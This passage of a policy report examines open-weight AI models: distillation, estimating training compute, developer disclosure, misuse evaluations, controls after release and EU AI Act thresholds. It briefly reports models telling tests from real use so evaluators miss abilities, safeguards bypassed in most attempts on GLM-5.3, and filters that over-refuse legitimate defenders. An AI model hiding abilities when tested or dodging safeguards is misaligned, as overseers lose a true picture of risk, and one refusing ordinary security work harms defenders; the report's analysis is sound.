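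Distillation is the mechanism that most clearly favours the followers, because it lets them learn from a model that someone else paid to develop. In the strict sense, distillation means training a smaller model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so they would train on its answers instead, which most people also call distillation.

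In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training models on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges contained 100 billion tokens in total, based on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. That is less than 1 per cent of the text Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2, but Lambert thinks it is enough to improve post-training meaningfully.

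Z.ai faced a similar accusation in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on security tasks, suggested the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, so any training on GPT-5.5's answers would have come late in GLM-5.2's development.

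Such claims are hard to prove from the models themselves. One method is to look for words and phrases that two models both overuse. Epoch AI says the results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but it isn't sure how much weight to give them. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

The effects of distillation are easier to study. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using 800,000 examples totaling about 4 billion tokens. The table shows their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

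| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH. A developer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate the benefit of distillation.

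Broader evidence suggests a smaller saving. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

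Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Developers that distill other models still need to do their own reinforcement learning, because models learn many kinds of tasks partly through their own trial and error. Closed developers can also withhold their best models so that others cannot distill them.

If distillation is worth a factor of five, it shrinks a tenfold gap to twofold. With efficiency improving 2.5-fold a year, open developers would close the remaining gap in about nine months, which is close to the lag that Tveit Ihle found on private benchmarks. The factor of five is a guess, so the match may be a coincidence, but this rough calculation shows that open developers could trail by less than a year without being better at research than closed ones.

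### The weakening link between compute and capability

The same improvements lower the compute needed for a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI gives Llama 4 Scout an ECI score of 129, one point above Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta trained it with a ninth of the compute less than nine months later. The typical rate is slower, because this pair compares an efficient model with one that used a lot of compute for its level. Even if the compute needed falls 2.5-fold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later. A law that sets its threshold at a fixed number of operations may therefore stop covering new models with the same capability.

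Training compute is also a weaker guide than it once was to how models of the same period compare. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out within seven months of each other and scored 147, 150 and 148 in Epoch AI's 2026 data. Their estimated training compute was 5 × 10^26, 6.6 × 10^25 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 used the most compute, about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, but had the lowest score.

Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, partly because finding new methods takes so many experiments. But to judge what a model can do, a regulator needs to know when it was trained and whether it learned from a stronger model, as well as how much compute its training used.

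## What does open release reveal about a training run?

Outsiders can use a model's published weights to work out how much computation each training token took, but not how many tokens there were. They can calculate the total computation only if the developer also states the token count, usually in a technical report. Most developers who publish such reports state it. But the estimates in the earlier sections use assumed token counts for several of the largest releases of 2026, including Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open.

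### What the files show

An open-weight release normally consists of the weight files and a short configuration file. The weight files hold the model's parameters in labelled blocks, so anyone can count the parameters. The configuration file lists the number of layers, their width, the vocabulary size and, for a mixture-of-experts model, how many experts it has and how many process each token. Running the model requires these details, so a developer who wants people to use it has to publish them.

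The same details give the number of active parameters. The larger of the two Japanese LLM-jp-4 models has 32 billion parameters and sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. Its active parameters are therefore one-sixteenth of those in the experts plus all of those outside them, or about 3 billion. The configuration also shows how attention works and whether the model runs some layers more than once, so an analyst can correct the 6ND formula for both.

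The files also show the number format used for the model's parameters. Tom's Hardware puts Kimi K3's download at about 1.56 terabytes, which works out to roughly 4.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 uses a compressed format called MXFP4, which averages 4.25 bits per number: 4 bits for the number itself, plus its share of a scaling factor that covers 32 numbers. The total is slightly higher presumably because Moonshot stored a small part of the model in a format with more bits per number.

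A developer can train a model in 16 bits and compress it afterwards, so the format of the released weights may differ from the format used in training. Someone estimating training compute from hardware therefore can't tell from the download alone which format to assume.

### What the files leave out

Each training step overwrites the previous weights, so the released files contain only the final values. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have about the same parameter count and file size, although Meta trained Llama 3 on more than seven times as many tokens. An outsider could test both models and guess from their scores which one had more training, but a FLOP estimate based on those scores would have the same large errors as the benchmark method for closed models.

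The weights don't reveal how much computation post-training used either. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training, and comparing the two sets of weights would show that they differ but not how much computation the extra training took. The files also don't list the chips Moonshot used or the runs it abandoned.

Released weights don't show how a developer's spending was divided among data preparation, experiments and the final training run. Data preparation and experiments can cost more than that run. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings and $2 million for the final pre-training run.

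Training data is also missing from most releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data description that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Developers of fully open models such as OLMo and K2-Horizon publish their data, but their training runs are much smaller than the largest open-weight ones.

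### Where token counts come from

A token count is a developer's claim about its own training run. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) makes that claim unusually easy to check, because it breaks the total into the number of training steps, the number of passages per step and the length of each passage. For the mixture-of-experts model, the stated figures imply passages of 4,096 tokens:

First phase: 1,500,000 × 1,024 × 4,096 = 6.3 × 10^12 tokens

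Second phase: 500,000 × 2,048 × 4,096 = 4.2 × 10^12 tokens

The larger LLM-jp-4 model has about 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller, dense model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, so it took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

Equal token counts from different developers don't always represent the same amount of text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, but says the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers tried. The model's tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The lower number is the right one for calculating compute because it is the number of tokens the model processed. To compare how much text two models learned from, an analyst would have to convert both counts to the same tokenizer.

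Some developers describe their hardware instead. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) bases the Korean model's compute budget on an assumed 70 days or so on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format, so at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation the budget would be 2.1 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training in an 8-bit format could double that. This range is much wider than the error in a typical 6ND calculation, and it describes the planned run rather than the completed one.

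Outsiders usually have to take a developer's token count on trust. Meta has published two different counts for Llama 2, and outsiders can't tell from the weights which is correct. A small error in DeepSeek V4 Pro's count could put its estimated pre-training compute on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. Fully open releases provide better evidence. For example, outsiders can check K2-Horizon's count against its published logs, data and intermediate versions.

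### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a yearly study, is the most detailed comparison of open and closed developers. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading model, from the origin of its training data to how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the research team gathered public information about the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 89 per cent before discussing the rest.

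The table shows how many of the nine questions about compute each company answered adequately, and whether it stated the size of its training data.

| Company | Model | Weights | Compute questions (of 9) | Size of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 9 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 4 | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 2 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 2 | No |
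| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 1 | Yes |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 9 | Yes |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 1 | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 1 | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 1 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 0 | No |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 0 | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 0 | No |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 0 | No |

Open developers answered about 40 per cent of the compute questions on average, compared with about 17 per cent for closed developers. Without IBM and Writer, one very transparent company in each group, the averages fall to about 25 and 5 per cent.

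Only IBM and Writer disclosed the total compute for their final training runs. But outsiders who have a model's weights and know the amount of training data have nearly everything they need to calculate its training compute. Four of the five open developers published both, while seven of the eight closed developers did not disclose the amount of data. The scores on the compute questions therefore understate how much open release helps outsiders estimate compute.

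Across all 100 questions, the open developers averaged about 50 points and the closed ones about 35. The open developers' scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for closed developers. Wan and colleagues also found that companies were most secretive about the models that Epoch AI believes took the most compute.

The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall probably comes from changes to the questions, of which 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that its model had taken 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent the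 year before.

### Do newer models come with better reports?

Developers often disclose less about a new model than about the one before it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined 41 language model releases from 17 families, classing 27 as open-weight and 14 as open-source. They scored each release on 24 pre-training questions from the index. They used ChatGPT to draft the scores, then both checked every answer against the technical reports and related documents.

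Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within ten families. The newer release scored lower in 11 of the 24 comparisons, higher in 6 and the same in 7. DeepSeek's first three releases scored 6 out of 24, and its score then fell to 5, 4 and 3, the last for V4 Flash. A lower score doesn't show that a developer was deliberately hiding something. Some developers may have reused an old method without saying so, and Islam and Zaman credited earlier documents only if the developer had stated that they still applied.

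Open-source releases averaged 16 points and open-weight ones 5. Much of that difference follows from the definitions, since publishing data and code both makes a model open source and earns points. The results are more informative on the questions related to compute:

| Information | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Open-source releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 23 | 14 |
| Number and type of chips | 9 | 10 |
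| Who provided the computing | 6 | 11 |
| How long training took | 1 | 1 |
| Total training compute | 0 | 2 |

The last row understates how much outsiders can know about the compute these models took, because the index gives a point only to developers who both state a total and explain how they measured or estimated it. Meta stated a total for Llama 3.1 405B but got no point because it didn't explain its method to the researchers' satisfaction, although outsiders can reproduce the figure almost exactly from its published parameter and token counts. They should usually be able to do the same calculation for the 37 releases with a stated amount of data. A release that covers several models earned a point if the developer gave the information for any one of them.

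The disclosure rate of 37 out of 41 is probably higher than the rate for open-weight models in general, because Islam and Zaman included few models without a technical report. They also chose the releases themselves, so the sample can't show how common disclosure is across the field.

### Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B

Open-weight releases can differ greatly in how much they tell outsiders about training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives enough detail to check the 405B's training compute against its token count and its hardware. Llama 3.1 still scored only 8 out of 24 in the audit, mainly because Meta said little about where its data came from. For the first Llama, Meta had named seven sources and their shares, such as 67 per cent from the web archive Common Crawl and 4.5 per cent from Wikipedia. For Llama 3.1 it gave only broad categories: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning,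 and the rest code and text in several languages.

Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, scored 1 out of 24 in the audit. Its one point must be for describing the stages of training, because every release earned that point. Mistral therefore got no credit for stating the amount of data, the chips or the compute, although anyone can download the model and count its 7 billion parameters.

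If Mistral trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, the training run took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. If it trained on 15 trillion, as Meta did for the small Llama 3 model, the run took about 6 × 10^23. The first figure is below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, and the second is well above it.

A low score doesn't always prevent a good compute estimate. V4 Flash scored 3, but DeepSeek published the token count for the larger V4 Pro, which made it possible to calculate V4 Pro's pre-training compute to within a few per cent.

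### What model cards add

Many people who download a model see only the model card on its download page, not its technical report. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for words related to safety and recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable-use policy.

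Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card. A keyword search found safety-related fields for 376 models, a licence for 425 and a use policy for only 106. These counts are generous, because the search treats a sentence warning that the model may produce harmful content the same as a careful safety evaluation. The most downloaded models did not have more thorough cards than the others. Thoroughness depended mainly on the developer. Meta and Google mentioned safety topics more often than Alibaba's Qwen team did.

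Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models influenced theirs. A developer may have distilled another model or used one to judge its own model's answers. The weights contain no reliable record of such help, and even a perfect estimate of training compute would not reveal an undisclosed teacher model. Chae and colleagues did not measure how many model cards state training compute.

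### The run, the model and its use

Open release mainly helps regulators examine the finished model. It is less useful to those who want to see a training run while it is happening or know how people use the model.

Developers release weights only after a training run ends. By the time anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's chips had spent more than two months on pre-training. A run may also end without a release, as Behemoth's seems to have done. To find out about a run in progress, a regulator needs reports from the developer, records from the cloud company that rents out the chips, or records of who owns large numbers of chips. These sources work the same way whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

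Cloud records would miss many of the largest developers. Wan and colleagues found public information about who provided the computing for nine of the 13 companies. Seven of those nine, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, used their own chips. Chip records could cover those companies but would show only how much computing they could do, not whether they used it to train one huge model, train several small ones or answer customers' questions.

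Once the weights are public, anyone can test the model, study its internal workings or alter it to see how well its safeguards withstand changes, all without asking the developer. The files also stay the same, so another researcher can repeat the test years later. SemiAnalysis could test Llama 2 70B in 2026 because the model's weights were still available. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it, after which outsiders cannot repeat an earlier test.

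Even a thorough test can be hard to interpret without the training data, because that data may have included the test questions. None of the 13 companies in the index, and none of the developers behind the 41 releases in the audit, fully reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests. For fully open models, researchers can at least search the data themselves.

When developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer see how people use it. A closed model's developer handles every request on its own servers or through partners. Anthropic could therefore publish an analysis of one million conversations with Claude and give a figure for the exchanges it accused MiniMax of using for distillation. Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them. The developer receives no information about use on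 someone's own computer.

Hosting companies can still see some of this use. Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run, so they must send their requests to a company with enough chips. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. The hosting companies have records of these requests that the original developer may not have. Small models such as Muse Glimmer can run on a personal computer without any company's involvement.

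Closed developers don't necessarily share the usage data they see, either. Wan and colleagues found that no company, open or closed, published detailed figures on how much people used its leading model.

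## What can still be controlled after weights are released?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, make anyone install a correction or see what people do with the model. The strongest controls therefore come before release, when the developer chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish it. After release, the websites that distribute models and the companies that own the chips to run them have some control. The companies that own the chips have more influence over large models than over small ones.

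### What changes at release

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open release. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation.

When the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it can correct the model on its own servers, and every user gets the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version too, but people who have the old one may never switch. Many products can depend on the same few open-weight models, so an uncorrected flaw may affect all of them.

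The developer of a closed model can also cut off a user. Axios notes that OpenAI would probably detect and ban an attacker who used ChatGPT, while no company could do that to someone running GLM-5.2 privately. People who have the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. Some weaken them by accident, because further training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

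*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if its developer lets them train it further. But the developer can still inspect what customers do and close their accounts.

### Evidence of risk

Several organisations tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it in June 2026. The non-profit SaferAI gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

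SaferAI ran GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own interface, where Z.ai could have blocked such requests with a filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to risky biology requests, found that most refusals came from the provider's filters. SaferAI's result therefore reflects how Z.ai ran its service as well as how it trained the model, and open release did not cause it. Z.ai could add a filter to its interface at any time, but the filter would not affect downloaded copies.

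The American government's assessment was less stark. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

A model that never refuses is dangerous only if it is also good at the task. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on hardware it controlled. The model did best on short technical tasks, but it also solved three that required several steps and a new approach after the first one failed. Even on some tasks it did not finish, it ran code on the target or got into an internal network.

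GLM-5.3 followed in August and is better at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques that got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI, which has no product to sell, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

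Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it adapted the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with other open and closed models. OpenAI wanted to learn what a capable attacker could do with the weights, which testing the published model would not show.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, summarises some of the findings. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological risk. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, scored about as well, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

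All of this evidence concerns what models can do, not harm that has happened. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence for either side, because nobody monitors downloaded copies.

### The case for openness

Open release makes some of this testing possible. Irregular could run GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, and outside testers can use the same public tools a criminal would.

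Safety researchers also need weights for some of their work. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, often requires direct access to the weights, which paid interfaces do not normally provide. If every capable model were closed, only AI companies and the people they selected could do this research on the best models.

Running a model locally also protects privacy, since a hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company. A clinic without a reliable internet connection can use one too. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute also lists as benefits that users can customise the model, save money and build on something its provider cannot change or switch off. That last benefit and the main risk both arise because the developer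 cannot withdraw the model from anyone, including hospitals and criminals.

Open weights help competition because companies and governments can build on models that they could not afford to train. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. People in other countries can download a smaller open-weight model and adapt it to their own language or institutions. The economic value is hard to state because, as Özcan and colleagues found, few studies look at open-weight models specifically. They had to infer the benefits from research on open science and open-source software.

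Open weights also help defenders. After an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate. Investigators have to examine confidential records and malicious code. Running a model on their own machines keeps the evidence private and prevents a provider's filter from mistaking their work for an attack. Such mistakes are a realistic worry, because the filters in *BioSecBench-Refusal* seemed to react more to alarming words than to actual danger. A model that refuses too often for SaferAI to test would also frustrate many defenders.

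The Hugging Face case shows that open-weight models can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers. Zhang thinks attackers may have the advantage, because they need only one way in while defenders must guard every one. Defenders also can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them throughout their most important systems. However, a defender who finds a flaw first can have it fixed for everyone. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic gave them this closed model before attackers had anything similar, whereas an open release reaches both sides on the same day.

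Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering an alternative would drive people to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, all of which are harder to oversee. The evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade hardware controls. In a Gartner survey, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but that figure does not separate open models from closed ones.

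### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues propose weighing these arguments by marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing a model adds to what attackers can already do. That risk is small if the model gives dangerous information that is easy to find elsewhere, but it may be large if the model does something attackers could not do before.

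How much an open-weight release adds to what attackers can do depends heavily on what it is compared with. GLM-5.3 gave most attackers something new, even though Anthropic had announced a model with similar hacking skills months earlier, because Anthropic had restricted that model, Mythos Preview, to trusted defenders. The useful comparison is with tools that attackers can get, including closed models whose safeguards they can defeat. Zhang notes that researchers often struggle to agree on that baseline.

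What can still be controlled also changes as models improve, because better reasoning can make a theoretical misuse practical. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with 12 open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and concludes that Beam has only a limited effect on the risk of biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. That may well be right, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so this method can hide a gradual increase in risk.

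Suppose ten successive releases each make a successful attack 5 per cent more likely than it was after the previous release. Each release would look nearly harmless, but together they would make an attack 63 per cent more likely. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative increase in risk as well as the increase from the latest release.

### Controls before release

**Evaluation.** Testing is a developer's last chance to find out that it should not publish a model. For an open-weight model, testing has to cover what others could turn the model into. Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's gains just by training GLM-5.2 further. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with enough skill, data and chips could have made similar gains, which a test of GLM-5.2 as published would have missed.

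How testers score refusals matters for the same reason. Three of the biology tests in the Beam report count a refusal as a wrong answer. If Beam refused often, its scores would understate what it could do after someone removed its safeguards.

Even careful tests cannot prove that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers may overlook dangerous abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that extensive testing could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A company that keeps its model closed can respond to such doubt by watching for misuse after release.

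**Filtering training data.** A developer can remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful further training far better than models corrected after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. They consider filtering one of the most durable defences available.

However, a user can give a filtered model the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering probably works better for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, than for hacking, which relies on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

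**Staged release.** Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last, after a planned two-week delay. Such a delay gives defenders time to look for flaws and lets the developer change its mind.

Two weeks is short, though, compared with the several months that defenders with access to Mythos Preview had before a comparable open-weight model appeared. A developer could instead let only approved users download the weights, but a single leak would make them public.

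### Controls after release

A licence can prohibit harmful uses, but the developer has to discover violations and enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. Restrictions can also disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version. Licences work best against companies that fear lawsuits, but those are not the users most likely to plan a serious attack.

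Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope can check who downloads a model, require documentation and remove versions altered for abuse. Finding those versions is difficult, because Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Researchers have developed ways to trace an altered model to its original, but a determined uploader can defeat them. Removing a model from a site makes it harder to find, especially for casual users, but doesn't affect copies people already have.

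**Cloud providers.** Someone who cannot run a model on their own hardware must rent chips or use a company that hosts it. Kimi K3 is an important example of how much protection this dependence offers, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in Raschka's December 2026 comparison, is built on it.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run K3, but a small group of attackers may need far fewer. According to Tom's Hardware, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, call for at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and more machines for heavy traffic. Epoch AI used a price of $2 an hour for the H100, an older chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost $128 an hour, or about $3,100 a day. GB300s cost more, but even several times that amount would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

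K3 is therefore too large for home computers, but serious attackers could still use it. Most of them would have to rent chips or send requests to a hosting company, which makes their activity harder to hide. A cloud provider can verify its customers' identities, although it may not see what they run. A hosting company can filter requests and ban users, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Attackers can get around these checks if they find a less careful company, possibly in another country.

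The protection will also fade. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by up to a year, and K3 was about three months behind the best when it came out in July 2026. If that pattern continues, people could run a model that matches K3 on a home computer, without a cloud provider, by about April 2027.

Gomes proposes building controls into chips. A chip could prove what it was running, and could limit large jobs that lacked this proof. The system would have to deal with chips already in use, work across huge numbers of machines and protect civil liberties. Reporting on what people run would also take away some of the privacy that leads them to use open-weight models.

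Another proposal is to encrypt the weights so that they work only with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model. Encryption would also make the model less open, because people who downloaded the files would still need permission to use them.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The voluntary framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 puts most of the responsibility on the developer before release. They ask developers to set lower limits on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot add restrictions later. They also ask developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, to test again after any important change to the data, training methods or tools, and to give auditors full access to the model. EU law requires some of these steps for systemic-risk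 models.

The developer then assigns the model to one of three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even if someone modifies the model to cause harm | Publish the weights with documentation and follow reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer the model through an interface while considering release |
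| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

The framework gives no numerical boundaries between the zones. Developers must judge where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Two companies could therefore put the same model in different zones.

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. This comparison is a poor measure of marginal risk when attackers cannot use the best closed models. GLM-5.3 did not clearly surpass Anthropic's Mythos models, so it might have avoided the strictest requirements, even though it gave many attackers capabilities they had lacked.

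Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging. About a month after Z.ai was due to publish the weights, Fasano and colleagues could still get past the model's safeguards in most attempts. Z.ai released the model before the framework came out, so the company had not yet committed to these rules. But according to the framework's own analysis, current safeguards are easy to remove, which would mean that staging alone could not have made the release safe.

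New evidence could also move a model into the red zone after release. The developer cannot withdraw the model at that point, and Tse and colleagues leave the response to others, including hosting sites, companies that run the model and defenders.

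## How does the EU AI Act treat open models above its threshold?

Developers of open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP normally have the same duties under the AI Act as developers of closed ones. The Act excuses developers of smaller models from some documentation if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, but this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

The Act leaves several important terms vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 explaining how it interprets them. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office and plans to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

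### The two compute tests

The Commission treats a model as probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model's abilities matter more than this number, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the rules because it does one narrow job. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after a public consultation. Several of its original examples below that level were research models trained by universities and non-profit groups, and it decided they were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

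The developer is usually the "provider", the Act's term for whoever must comply, even if it is based outside the EU and gives the model away. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as placing the model on the EU market, and the developer, not the site's owner, remains the provider. A developer can avoid the role by clearly excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

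The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That makes it a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of this rule, still had the 10^25 figure after the EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should be adjusted as training methods and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks.

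The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. This power could matter for efficient open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index with compute well under the threshold. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

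### What counts towards the total

For the 10^25 test, the Commission wants developers to count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Yes |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merged or built on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer threw away | Yes |
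| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Research and failed experiments | No |

The 10^23 test uses a narrower count for ordinary models, which includes only computation that directly changes the parameters.

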